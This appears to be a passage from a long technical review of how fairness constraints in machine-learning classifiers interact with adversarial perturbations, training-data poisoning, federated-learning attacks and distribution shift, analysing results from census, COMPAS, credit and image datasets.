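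The fairness penalty was λ times the sum, over groups, of the difference between the group's average loss and the overall average. λ ranged from 0 to 2, and each setting was run ten times from different random starts. A second method raised each group's loss to the power q + 1 so that training concentrated on the groups with the highest losses. With q = 2, a group with an average loss of 0.6 gets nine times the weight of a group with an average loss of 0.2.

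The finished networks were tested with two attacks. RFGSM takes a random step and then changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the loss, with a limit on the change to any one pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps to increase the loss, here with a limit on the total size of the change.

As λ rose, the groups' error rates moved closer together, but ordinary and boundary errors generally increased. Fair networks had boundary errors up to 9% larger than those of unconstrained networks. The preprint *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* describes this as a relative increase, so a boundary error of 20% would rise to at most 21.8%. In the two-curve example, boundary error nearly tripled.

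The fair networks generally classified fewer pictures correctly before the attack, so there were fewer correct answers for the attack to change. Lower accuracy alone therefore can't explain the increase. If anything, the 9% figure understates how much more fragile the remaining correct answers became.

The evidence about distance to the boundary is weaker. That distance is hard to compute in a large network, so Tran and colleagues instead used the difference between the probabilities of the network's first and second choices. This difference measures confidence, which can change even when the boundary does not move. For example, halving a network's raw outputs before converting them to probabilities would shrink the difference for every picture without changing any decision or the perturbation needed to reverse it. The boundary errors come from actual attacks and don't have this problem.

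Mild fairness interventions sometimes improved accuracy. In the age task, low values of q reduced ordinary error, perhaps because the extra emphasis on groups the network performed poorly on kept it from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Larger values of q increased the error again.

Tran and colleagues also combined the fairness penalty with adversarial training on the ethnicity task. Stronger adversarial training reduced robust error at every value of λ they tried, but it considerably increased errors on unaltered pictures.

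On the ethnicity task, the proposed ramp loss lowered both the ordinary errors and the boundary errors of the fair networks. The preprint's appendices repeat the comparison with other data, networks and attacks, and report fairer and more robust classifiers in "the vast majority of the cases". Both networks in each comparison are trained under the fairness constraint, so the results show that the ramp loss is a better way to impose it, not that the constraint has no drawbacks.

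### Object classes as protected groups

In CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the "protected groups" are the classes themselves, such as cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, so equal error rates across them don't make a network fair to any group of people. UTKFace does show people, but the network again appears to predict the same attribute that defines the groups. It assigns each face to an ethnic category, and the penalty equalises its error rates across those categories. A lender would instead want to predict repayment and compare error rates across ethnic groups, which is a different problem. Tran and colleagues themselves call predicting race from a face a flawed task that raises deep ethical concerns.

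The experiments therefore extend the theorem to flexible networks, many features and more than two classes. But they keep its most important restriction, that group and label coincide, so they can't show what happens when the two differ.

### A parity limit on census records

Rivas and Frank did separate the groups from the label in the census experiment described in the opening section. They left sex out of the models' inputs and used it only to enforce the fairness limit and measure the results. They tried five values of the limit on both a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units.

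The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over three runs, without an attack and under the strongest attack. That attack can change inputs by up to 0.3 standard deviations, which is about four years of age or four hours of work a week.

| Limit | Logistic, no attack | Logistic, attack | Drop | Network, no attack | Network, attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.02% | 71.88% | 2.14 | 77.53% | 74.20% | 3.33 |
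| 0.025 | 72.68% | 70.67% | 2.01 | 76.39% | 73.07% | 3.32 |
| 0.020 | 71.29% | 69.19% | 2.10 | 75.47% | 72.11% | 3.36 |
| 0.015 | 69.14% | 67.30% | 1.84 | 74.32% | 71.09% | 3.23 |
| 0.010 | 67.31% | 65.33% | 1.98 | 72.95% | 69.89% | 3.06 |
| 0.005 | 61.12% | 58.98% | 2.14 | 69.93% | 66.95% | 2.98 |

Tightening the limit lowers accuracy in every column, but it barely changes the drop in accuracy caused by an attack. The tightest limit lowers the logistic regression's accuracy by 12.9 points both with and without an attack. The figures in the opening section came from the limit of 0.015, which Rivas and Frank use for their main comparisons.

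In every run at a limit of 0.015, the constrained logistic regression was 4.1 to 4.9 points less accurate under attack than the unconstrained one, and the constrained network was 2.6 to 3.9 points less accurate than its unconstrained counterpart. The constrained and unconstrained models differed much less in how much accuracy they lost to the attack, and each run changed the data split, the starting weights and the attack's random start together. Three such runs are too few to tell whether the constraint slightly reduces this loss or has no effect on it, but they are evidence against a large increase.

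The same drop in accuracy is proportionally larger for a model that starts closer to chance. The attack lowers the unconstrained logistic regression's accuracy by 2.14 points, which is 9% of its 24-point advantage over chance. Under the tightest limit, the drop is the same, but the model starts only 11 points above chance and loses 19% of that advantage. For the network, the share lost rises from 12% to 15%. At the middle limit, the shares change by about one percentage point, which is too small to support much of a conclusion.

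Accuracy also depends on the cut-off. Rivas and Frank predict "high earner" whenever a score reaches 0.5. They also report the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen person who earns less, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. Under the strongest attack, the limit of 0.015 lowers that probability only from 0.857 to 0.854 for logistic regression and from 0.870 to 0.865 for the network. The constrained models still rank people almost as well, and much of their lost accuracy comes from giving fewer people a score above 0.5. A different cut-off might recover some of that accuracy, but would probably change the fairness gap too.

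The constraint also affected the groups differently, which the overall average doesn't show. With the constraint, the attack on the logistic regression reversed 2.4% of correct decisions about men, down from 3.3%, but 1.1% of those about women, up from 0.7%. This fits the earlier argument that a constraint's effect depends on which way each group's threshold moves. The constrained model predicted high income for fewer men and slightly more women, which plausibly moved the boundary away from most men and towards a region with more women. For the network, both shares fell slightly with the constraint.

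### The missing control

Rivas and Frank ran three of the four combinations needed to isolate the effect of fairness. The cells below show the drop in points, first for logistic regression and then for the network. The constrained figures use a limit of 0.015.

| | No fairness constraint | Fairness constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.33 and 15.52 | Not tested |
| Adversarial training | 2.14 and 3.33 | 1.84 and 3.23 |

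Tran and colleagues' main claim, that a fairness penalty makes an ordinary model easier to attack, concerns the top row. Rivas and Frank's comparison is in the bottom row, where adversarial training has already removed about four-fifths of the drop. Adversarial training counteracts any change that makes small perturbations more damaging, so a constraint could make an ordinary model noticeably more fragile but have no visible effect on an adversarially trained one. Both sets of results may therefore be right, even apart from the difference in how they define groups.

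Rivas and Frank say this control remains to be run, along with a version that uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable limit. The control would take thirty more training runs on a small data set (three for each combination of two models and five limits), so it is one of the easier gaps to fill in this subject.

The attack used in training was also weaker than the one used in testing. Its nominal limit was 0.3, but it took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so it could move a field by at most 0.10. The hardened models still held up well against the full 0.3, but models trained against a stronger attack might respond differently to a fairness constraint.

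### Closing one gap and reversing another

The same experiment shows how much the choice of fairness definition matters. The gaps below are in percentage points and were measured without an attack. A positive number means men have the higher rate.

| Limit | Logistic, parity gap | Logistic, true-positive gap | Network, parity gap | Network, true-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 17.3 | 18.3 | 8.7 |
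| 0.025 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 15.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.020 | 12.1 | 3.6 | 12.8 | −2.8 |
| 0.015 | 9.1 | −3.0 | 10.0 | −8.7 |
| 0.010 | 6.7 | −7.4 | 7.9 | −13.5 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | −17.9 | 4.1 | −21.6 |

As the demographic-parity gap narrows, the true-positive gap shrinks to zero and then reverses. With no limit, both models correctly identify a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, but under the tightest limit they identify a much larger share of the women.

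The cause is that about 31% of the men in the data are high earners, compared with 11% of the women. If a model predicts high income for 15% of each group, even a perfect ranking would identify fewer than half of the high-earning men, but it could identify every high-earning woman. With rates this far apart, full demographic parity makes a reversal likely, though not inevitable.

Most of the change comes from men losing positive predictions. Among 1,000 men, the unconstrained logistic regression correctly identifies about 180 high earners, and the version with a limit of 0.015 identifies about 131. Among 1,000 women, the number rises only from 46 to 51. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, because the gap narrows mainly by making one group worse off.

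Rivas and Frank prove that, for the gap to reverse, the women's true-positive rate has to rise relative to the men's by more than the original gap. For logistic regression at 0.015, the relative change was 20.3 points and the original gap was 17.3, leaving a 3-point gap in women's favour. The exact crossing point is uncertain. The gap changed sign in 18 of 24 cases, counting each run at each attack strength separately, and one of the three logistic regressions at 0.015 still favoured men under the strongest attack.

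The attack changed these results little. Under the tightest limit, it moved the logistic regression's true-positive gap from −17.9 to −19.9 points. The inequality that the constraint introduced was about as stable under attack as its improvement in parity, so a "robustly fair" model may also be robustly unfair by another definition. A developer who wanted equal opportunity could have stopped tightening the limit between 0.020 and 0.015, where the average gap crosses zero. Accuracy without an attack would then have fallen by about 3 to 5 points instead of 13.

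### Attacks that aim at fairness

An attacker might care less about causing errors than about making a model treat groups differently. In the opening section's example, a bank has 100 applicants in group A, 60 of whom would repay, and 50 in group B, 20 of whom would repay. A completely successful attack on demographic parity would get everyone in A approved and everyone in B refused. The gap in approval rates would be 100 percentage points, but 60% of the decisions would still be correct. A completely successful attack on accuracy would make every decision wrong. The bank would approve only the defaulters, who make up 40% of A and 60% of B. Equalized odds would hold perfectly, since in both groups every defaulter would get a loan and no repayer would.

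The two goals look quite different at these extremes, but real attacks are limited to small changes. In *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025) agree with Chai and Wang that, for such attacks, hardening a model against either kind helps against the other. They also describe attacks on different fairness definitions as equivalent. Chai and Wang, in what appears to be an earlier version of the same work, prove the more limited claim that a completely successful attack on demographic parity also makes the equalized-odds gap as large as possible. The converse is false. If an attacker made the bank wrong about everyone in A and right about everyone in B, the equalized-odds gap would be at its maximum, but the bank would still approve the same share of each group, exactly 40%.

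The preprint presents a training method that perturbs inputs to cause errors, as ordinary adversarial training does, and adds a standard fairness method before, during or after training. It tests the method on four data sets. The table gives the demographic-parity gap, in percentage points, for the version that adjusts predictions after training. Strength is the largest change the attack may make to a feature.

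| Data | Groups | Strength in training | Gap, no attack | Gap at strength 0.1 | Gap at strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Race | 0.2 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| CelebA photographs | Age | 0.1 | 4 | 13 | 47 |
| German credit | Sex | 0.01 | 2 | 14 | 71 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.005 | 5 | 36 | 84 |

The method keeps the gap small on Adult but not on COMPAS. Under an attack of strength 0.1, the COMPAS model flagged 60% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend and 2% of the white ones. Before the attack, the two rates were within two points of each other. This is a severe test, because the attack is twenty times stronger than any in the model's training. For each data set, Chai and Wang trained with the strongest perturbation at which training still converged, and the gaps were larger on the data sets where that perturbation was weaker. The protection therefore seems to extend only modestly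 beyond the attacks a model has trained on.

The Adult result is also less impressive than it looks, because the model identified only 28% of white high earners and 26% of Black high earners before any attack. A model that predicts low income for nearly everyone can have only a small parity gap. At an attack strength of 0.5, the gap was still only 8 points, but the model identified just 9% of Black high earners.

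The preprint includes models with a fairness method but no adversarial training, the combination missing from the census experiment. Under an attack on demographic parity, their gaps rose as sharply as those of unconstrained models, so fairness methods alone gave no protection. In one CelebA example, a perturbation of 0.1 widened the true-positive gap between younger and older people from 3 points to 86. These tests measure how well fairness withstands attacks on it, but they don't show whether the same constraints make errors easier to cause.

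Chai and Wang also trained a network on inputs perturbed to widen the parity gap, then attacked its accuracy. On the Adult dataset, it kept its accuracy much better than an ordinary network did. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that fairness work improves robustness. However, the benefit came from training on perturbed inputs, and that training did not require groups to have equal rates.

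### Unequal protection from adversarial training

A larger body of research examines the reverse question of whether making a model robust makes it less fair. Xu and colleagues found that adversarial training leaves some image classes with much lower accuracy than others, both with and without an attack. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, found that stronger perturbations in training widen the differences in robust accuracy between classes. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *FAIR-TAT*, describe the usual pattern, in which distinctive classes gain protection while hard-to-recognise classes suffer.

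*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 22 published robust models. For each class, it calculated a guaranteed lower bound on the perturbation needed to change a decision. Cats were the least protected class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models, and more robust models tended to have larger gaps between their best- and worst-protected classes. Those larger gaps may partly reflect higher overall robustness, because doubling every class's protection would also double the gap.

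Tran and colleagues credit Nanda and colleagues (2021) and Xu and colleagues with showing that adversarial training can disproportionately harm some protected groups. Rivas and Frank's results on census data are mixed. Adversarial training lowered the logistic regression's true-positive rate by 4 percentage points for men and 9 for women, but it also made the model more robust for both groups. The attack reversed 19% of the ordinary model's correct decisions about men and 6% of those about women, compared with 3% and under 1% after adversarial training.

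These experiments don't show how a fairness constraint affects robustness, because they change a model's robustness and then measure its fairness. They would also show the reverse effect only if both properties depended on a single setting, as in the two-curve model. Real models have many more settings. Rivas and Frank's logistic regression has a weight for each of its 102 inputs, and training produced weights that narrowed the fairness gap without enlarging the drop.

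## Experiments with poisoned training data

The worst-case proofs imply that an adversary who corrupts a small group's records can harm a model trained for equalized odds far more than one trained without a fairness constraint. Experiments with real records show a smaller effect in the same direction, and its size varies greatly between data sets. Poisoning can also make unconstrained models unfair. In one study of models that several organisations train together, the system with a fairness constraint stayed much fairer under attack than the one without.

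### Equalized odds on COMPAS and Adult

In 2020, Chang and colleagues ran what they believed was the first direct test. They trained logistic regressions on COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, and on Adult, with sex. They trained some models without a constraint and others with an equalized-odds constraint that allowed a gap of either 10 points or 1 point on the training data. They also randomly changed some of an unconstrained model's predictions until the training gap was exactly zero. They repeated each COMPAS experiment 100 times and each Adult experiment 50 times.

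The attacker in the table below adds records equal to 10% of the clean training set but can't change any features or labels. In the general attack, the attacker picks records that an unconstrained model gets badly wrong. The fairness-aware attack also favours records that widen the gap between groups. The table shows accuracy and the equalized-odds gap (in percentage points) on clean test data from COMPAS.

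| Allowed training gap | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, general | Accuracy, fairness-aware | Gap, no attack | Gap, general | Gap, fairness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 93.7% | 87.6% | Not reported | 21 | 26 | Not reported |
| 10 points | 94.0% | 81.5% | 80.6% | 11 | 19 | 29 |
| 1 point | 93.5% | 78.0% | 73.1% | 6 | 30 | 37 |
| Zero | 87.4% | 70.8% | 71.6% | 7 | 27 | 53 |

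The general attack doesn't depend on the fairness constraint, so it allows a direct comparison between constrained and unconstrained models. It lowers accuracy by 6 points in the unconstrained model and by 12 to 17 points in the constrained models.

Under the general attack, the fairness gap is about the same in the two tightly constrained models (30 and 27 points) as in the unconstrained one (26 points). Chang and colleagues stress a larger difference, in which the gap rises to 37 or 53 points in the tightly constrained models and only to 26 in the unconstrained one. Those figures come from different attacks, however. The experiment therefore shows that poisoning can cancel the benefit of a tight constraint, but not how unfair the unconstrained model would become if the attacker targeted its fairness.

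The attack exploits a very small subgroup. Of the about 2,111 records in the clean COMPAS training set, only 7%, or roughly 150, belonged to the smaller racial group and had the positive label. (The paper calls the larger group white and the smaller one Black, but the counts match the public COMPAS file with those names swapped.) The fairness-aware attack added 211 records, most of them to this subgroup.

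Suppose all 211 did, and a model classified every genuine record correctly and every added one incorrectly. It would appear to classify only 42% of the smaller group's positives correctly, compared with 100% of the larger group's. One way to close this false gap is to misclassify 58% of the larger group's positives. That group's positives make up 32% of the clean data, so overall accuracy would fall by about 18 points, close to the 20 points that the model with a 1-point limit actually lost.

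An unconstrained model doesn't have to fit the added records, and its accuracy on them stayed near zero. The model with a 1-point limit got about 20% of them right, but this lowered its accuracy on genuine records. The larger group lost the most accuracy in the constrained models, while the smaller group lost the most in the unconstrained one.

On Adult, the effects were much weaker. The general attack lowered accuracy by 0.3 points without a constraint and by 1 to 3 points with one. Attacks that left labels unchanged did not widen the test gap under the 10-point limit, but under the exact constraint the gap rose from 3 points to as much as 19. One reason for the smaller loss of accuracy is that high earners make up only 19% of the clean Adult data, so a model that labels everyone a low earner is still right 81% of the time. When the attacker could also flip labels, accuracy under the two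 tightest constraints fell to about 81%.

### How realistic the attack is

Chang and colleagues discarded the 40% of COMPAS records that were hardest to classify, which raised a typical model's accuracy from 67% to 94%. They then gave the discarded records to the attacker, and these made up 80% of the records the attacker could choose from. The poison consisted of real defendants' features and outcomes, but most of the available records were unlike those in the clean training and test sets. Adding hard cases to ordinary data, which already contain many, might do less damage. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the type of model and the fairness constraint.

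However, even adding random records from the same pool lowered accuracy under the 1-point limit from 93.5% to 89.2%, while the unconstrained model's accuracy stayed at about 94%. A constrained model may therefore be more sensitive to careless data collection as well as to deliberate attack.

The results also fit the theory of malicious noise fairly well. Poison equal to 10% of the clean set makes up 9.1% of the combined data, and in theory this much poison lowers an unconstrained model's accuracy by about 10 points in the worst case. The unconstrained models lost at most 9 points on either data set, even with flipped labels. On COMPAS, every constrained model lost more than 12 points under every targeted attack, and the largest loss was 22.5 points. On Adult, the largest loss among constrained models was 13 points.

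Blum and colleagues proved that equalized odds has no comparable limit when a group is about as small as the corrupted share of the data, and the attacked COMPAS subgroup was that small. The comparison is only approximate, because the 10-point limit assumes that some available rule is perfect and that the learner minimises the number of errors, whereas logistic regression minimises a smooth loss.

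### Flipped group labels

An attacker can also disable a fairness constraint by changing the records of applicants' group membership, without changing their features or outcomes. Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022) study an attacker who does this to make an unfair classifier appear fair, in *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*.

In the opening section's example, the bank approves 54 of 60 repayers in group A and 14 of 20 in group B. Suppose an attacker relabels four of group B's six refused repayers as members of group A. The bank now appears to approve 54 of 64 repayers in A (84%) and 14 of 16 in B (88%). The measured equal-opportunity gap shrinks from 20 points to 3, although no decision has changed. If the bank tolerates a gap of 5 points, its learner can return the original classifier, which is the most accurate available. The attack changes only 4 of 150 records (2.7%).

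Jo and colleagues prove that, among attacks that alter only labels and group membership, this kind needs the fewest changes to restore the unconstrained classifier. In a test on synthetic data, changing 3.2% of the records made three fair learners significantly unfair. Two of them, FR-Train and the method of Celis and colleagues, were designed to resist corrupted data. FR-Train had a clean validation set, while the fairness guarantee of the Celis method covers only small amounts of corruption.

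This attack can only undo the effect of the constraint, which leaves the bank with the model it would have had without a constraint. To make the model worse than that, the attacker would also have to change repayment labels, and that could harm an unconstrained learner too.

Ruiz Guinazu's 2025–2026 master's thesis at UCLouvain, *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks*, tests a demographic-parity version of the attack on five data sets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, bank marketing and law school admissions. It compares two constrained forms of logistic regression. The boundary model limits the covariance between group membership and distance from the decision boundary, while the maximum-entropy model applies the limit to predicted probabilities instead.

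Both were most vulnerable when the constraint was tight. At the tightest of five settings, the attack raised the maximum-entropy model's average parity gap from 6.3 points to 18.7. At the loosest setting, it added only 4.4 points. The attack also raised accuracy slightly at the tight settings, as expected if it pushed the model back towards the unconstrained one. These results agree with the theory for demographic parity, in which corrupted data can harm fairness much more than accuracy.

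The attack did not change the unconstrained model's accuracy or parity gap, but that gap already averaged about 23.5 points. The tightly constrained model was therefore still fairer on average than the unconstrained one, even though the attack had made the constraint less effective.

The thesis also tested an attack that adds specially optimised records to the training set. When these made up 15% of the set, the boundary model's gap rose from 7.4 points to 21.5, while its accuracy hardly changed. The maximum-entropy model's gap stayed low, at 6.3 points, but its accuracy fell, with the largest drop on the law school data, where it went from about 80% to 73%. The two models impose nearly the same constraint in different ways, and that difference mattered a great deal under this attack, but neither model did consistently better when the attacker flipped group labels.

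Ruiz Guinazu overstates the results in concluding that the vulnerability comes exclusively from the fairness constraint. The conclusion rests on the finding that neither attack had a statistically significant effect on the unconstrained model. But flipped group labels can't affect a model that never uses them, and the attack with added records, which the thesis describes as unstable, had increased unfairness on COMPAS when its inventors tested it. The thesis's stated rule for flipping labels would also widen the apparent gap instead of closing it whenever the protected group has the higher approval rate, so the figures may understate what a correct attack could do.

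### Unconstrained models as targets

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, attack models that have no fairness constraint. Their poisoned data strengthens the link between group membership and the label, so the model learns to approve one group and refuse the other. They prove that with enough poisoned data, a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent once the label is known, will decide by group alone. Its demographic-parity and equalized-odds gaps then reach 100 percentage points.

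They also tested four types of model on three data sets, with sex as the protected attribute. For logistic regression, the equalized-odds gap rose by 77 to 83 points. The gap reached its maximum of 100 in four of the twelve combinations of model and data set. It rose least, by 16 points, for the nearest-neighbour model on COMPAS.

These results required as many poisoned records as clean ones, ten times the proportion Chang and colleagues used. Accuracy also fell by 23 to 28 points for logistic regression and by up to 42 for naive Bayes. A developer would probably notice losses this large, although Chan and Tong describe the attack as preserving overall performance. An older attack in the same comparison raised the logistic regression's gap on COMPAS by 67 points and reduced accuracy by only 13 points, which is still noticeable.

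Chan and Tong's models take group membership as an input, which makes the attack easier. Many lenders could not lawfully use such a model, although other features can stand in for group membership. Chan and Tong leave models with fairness constraints to future work, so their study shows that the attack can make models without a constraint unfair, but not whether a constraint would make the attack easier or harder.

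### Defences that confuse minorities with poison

A common defence against poisoning is to remove unusual training examples. Methods that try to improve accuracy on small groups often give such examples more weight. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Like Oil and Water* that the two approaches interfere with each other.

They studied methods that aim to raise worst-group accuracy without knowing who belongs to which group. These methods have a similar purpose to group fairness constraints but don't require equal rates across groups. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a preliminary model and assumes that the examples it gets wrong come from neglected groups. It then trains a second model with more weight on those examples.

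Poisoned examples are also hard to learn, so the method amplifies them. On Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, Just Train Twice picked out about 95% of the smallest group and 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples, but only about 5% of the largest groups. Across the experiments, amplification raised attackers' success rates by 15 to 97 percentage points. In the most extreme case, it raised an attack's success rate from 0% to more than 97%.

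EPIc, a defence that removes isolated training examples as suspected poison, also removed many genuine examples from small groups. In one experiment, worst-group accuracy was 55% when the researchers kept the minority examples and 41% when the defence removed them. Combining EPIc with a method for helping small groups didn't solve the problem, because settings strict enough to stop the attack removed too many minority examples, and looser settings left enough poison for the other method to amplify.

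Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no rule based only on how badly a model fits an example can tell poisoned examples from minority ones. A developer who has reliable group labels doesn't need such a rule to find the minority examples. But attackers may also target the group labels, as the flipping attacks show.

### Attacks on models that several organisations train together

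In federated learning, organisations such as banks or hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each participant, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server. The server averages them and sends out the updated model, and the process repeats. A malicious client can send a deliberately biased update, so it doesn't need to plant false records.

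In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025) reverse a standard fairness method. Their malicious client minimises the usual loss minus a multiple of the fairness gap, which trains its model to be both accurate and unfair. They tested the attack on several ways of combining clients' updates, including two designed for fairness. In FairFed, the server gives less weight to clients whose fairness gap is far from the average. In FairTrade, each client trains under a fairness constraint. The table shows the demographic-parity gap on Adult, in percentage points, with the data divided among clients either randomly or by a personal attribute.

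| Method | Random: no attack | One attacker | Two attackers | By attribute: no attack | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 37.1 | 44.3 | 49.8 | 31.4 | 59.1 | 98.6 |
| Median of updates | 38.7 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 33.6 | 41.5 | 94.6 |
| FairFed | 36.8 | 44.2 | 49.8 | 32.4 | 60.5 | 98.3 |
| FairTrade | 2.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.5 |

FairFed does no better than plain averaging. When clients have similar data, their fairness gaps are similar too, so the server gives them nearly equal weights. Taking the median of the updates, a general defence against malicious clients, limits the damage from one attacker but fails against two when the data are divided by attribute.

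FairTrade keeps the gap below 9 points throughout. In relative terms its gap grows more, from 2.0 to 8.4 points, while the gap under plain averaging grows by only a third. But in points, FairTrade's increase is about half that of plain averaging on randomly divided data, and far smaller on data divided by attribute. FairTrade was also more accurate under attack in that second setting, where two attackers lowered its accuracy from 75% to 58% and that of plain averaging from 72% to 50%.

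This seems to contradict the results of Chang and colleagues, but the attacker's position is different. In their experiments, the learner measured each group's error rates on poisoned records, so the constraint pulled the model in the wrong direction. In a federated system, honest clients measure these rates on their own clean records, so their constraints probably pull the shared model back towards fairness in every round. If so, a fairness constraint's effect on robustness depends on whether an attacker can corrupt the data used to measure error rates.

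### Fairis and the limits of weighting clients by fairness

A server that rewards fairness gives attackers a new target, namely the rule for setting weights. FairFed compares each client's fairness gap with the average, so a client can keep its influence by being exactly as unfair as everyone else. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, propose a rule that uses each client's own gap instead:

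weight of a client = (η − its gap) / (sum of η − gap over all clients)

The gap is the equal-opportunity gap on a scale from 0 to 1, and η is a setting slightly above 1. Suppose three banks report gaps of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.85. With η = 1.01, their scores (η minus the gap) are 0.81, 0.81 and 0.16, so the most biased bank gets 9% of the total weight instead of the third it would get under equal weighting. With η = 1.32, it gets 17%.

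Trivedi and colleagues prove that a client's weight never reaches zero and that it falls as the client's own gap rises, if the other gaps stay the same. A biased client therefore can't obtain the weight it would have if it were perfectly fair. The total weight of a group of colluding clients also falls as any member becomes more biased. If the server also caps the size of each update, these results limit how far an attacker can move the shared model in one round. The researchers checked the main proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

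The proofs assume that every client, including the attacker, reports its gap honestly. This is a severe restriction, because a client willing to send a biased model could just as easily misreport its gap. Even honestly reported gaps can mislead. Suppose one bank approves all its repayers, 99 from group A and one from group B, while another refuses all its repayers, one from group A and 99 from group B. Each bank has a gap of zero, but together they approve 99% of group A's repayers and 1% of group B's.

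Trivedi and colleagues tested the rule with three clients, one of them malicious, and averaged the results over three runs. On Taiwanese credit-card data, an attacker whose accuracy fell by only about half a point received 19.8% of the weight, and one whose accuracy fell by 3.8 points received 15.2%. Equal weighting would have given each 33.3%, so the rule cut their weight by 41% and 54%, respectively.

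On Adult, the same rule gave the attacker slightly more than a third of the weight at every attack setting except the strongest, because the honest clients were so unfair on average that the attacker looked good by comparison. At the strongest setting, the attacker's weight fell to 18.3%, but its accuracy had changed by 20 points, which a server could detect in other ways.

Reducing an attacker's weight also did little for the honest clients' fairness. In the strongest attack on the Taiwanese data, Fairis cut the attacker's weight to 4.8%, but honest clients had fairness gaps between 41 and 54 points under every rule. On the German credit data, their average gap was 36.4 points with Fairis, 39.0 with plain averaging and 33.3 with FairFed.

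The attack on FairFed's rule worked, but only weakly. On the German data, a client that learned to match the average gap increased its weight from 34.2% to 34.9%. It had to give up about four-fifths of the bias it could otherwise have introduced, because the honest clients reported gaps of zero. On the other two data sets, the attacker kept more of its bias but never matched the average. Trivedi and colleagues did not test FairTrade, which they regard as the strongest published defence against this kind of attack, and they call that comparison the most important experiment missing from their paper.

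## Experiments with changed test data

When researchers test a model trained with a fairness constraint on data from another state, a later year or a different style of image, the gap that the constraint closed often partly reopens. In most direct comparisons, the constrained model is still fairer on the new data than the unconstrained one. It is usually only slightly less accurate on that data, though a few methods lose a lot of accuracy.

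An experiment can show how a fairness constraint affects robustness only if it tests models with and without the constraint. The census experiments below do this, as do the tests of worst-group training and of two methods for preserving fairness. The fairness tests on drawn faces and the analysis of measurement bias include no unconstrained model, so they show how constrained models behave but not whether the constraint helped.

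### From one state or year to another

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used US census surveys to build a replacement for the ageing Adult dataset. The new data cover all fifty states from 2014 to 2018, with about 1.66 million records for 2018 in the income task alone. They trained gradient-boosted tree models, which combine many small decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They measured fairness by the demographic-parity gap between white and Black people.

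When a model was trained in one state and tested in others, its accuracy and demographic parity gap could each go up or down. This was true both of unconstrained models and of models with thresholds adjusted to close the gap in the training state, so a model that satisfied demographic parity in that state could violate it elsewhere.

Time did less harm. A national model trained on 2014 data lost a little accuracy by 2018, but its fairness gap hardly changed, with or without a fairness intervention. Ding and colleagues leave open why fairness was more stable over time than across states, though four years is a short period for this comparison.

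A lender that works nationwide can avoid some of the problem by treating each state separately. Adjusting thresholds once for the whole country cut the national gap from 17.7 points to 0.3, and accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.2%. Training and adjusting a separate model in each state kept the national gap within one point of zero, and accuracy was 80.2%.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, ran a newer experiment on moving models between states. They trained income models on data from California and tested them on 11 other states, with race as the protected attribute. They also set a target for the share of people a model should predict to be high earners, based on the unconstrained model's predictions in California. The last column gives the largest difference between the predicted share and this target in any state,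 in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Largest miss of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 75.1% | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| Constraint in training | 76.0% | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Adjustment after training | 75.3% | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Mixture of reweighted models | 76.4% | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 | 40.3 |

The two standard methods, in the second and third rows, kept the gap well below the unconstrained model's without losing accuracy. When the constraint was equal opportunity, they reduced the true-positive gap from 8.1 points to 3.6 and 5.7, again without losing accuracy. But both methods strayed further from the target than the unconstrained model did.

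That second result is surprising, because in theory fairness should reduce such drift. If a bank approves 62% of group A and 34% of group B, its overall approval rate is 34% plus 28 points times group A's share of applicants. Those 28 points are the parity gap, so a model with no gap has the same approval rate for any mix of groups. Across the real states, however, each ten-point rise in the white share of residents lowered the two constrained models' rates by about 1.5 and 2.2 points, while the unconstrained model's rate changed by only 0.4 points.

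The states must therefore differ in more than their racial mix. One possible explanation is that two differences partly cancel in the unconstrained model. The model predicts high incomes more often for white people, which raises its rate of high-income predictions in whiter states, but those states may also have lower incomes than California, which would lower the rate. A constraint would remove much of the first effect and leave the second.

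The mixture in the fourth row is Taturyan and colleagues' own method. It combines models trained on data reweighted to many racial mixes. It picks the combination whose component models have the lowest weighted average loss, considering only combinations whose overall rate stays close enough to the target across those mixes. Shifty is an older method for preserving fairness when group proportions change. Its tiny gap, low accuracy and very large miss suggest that it gave nearly everybody the same answer.

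A measured fairness gap can also change even if the population stays the same. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) describes training 10,000 classifiers, each on 1,000 records drawn from HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications. Measured fairness varied a great deal from one sample to the next, so some gaps that seem to return on new data may never have been fully eliminated.

### Curvature and the reopening of gaps

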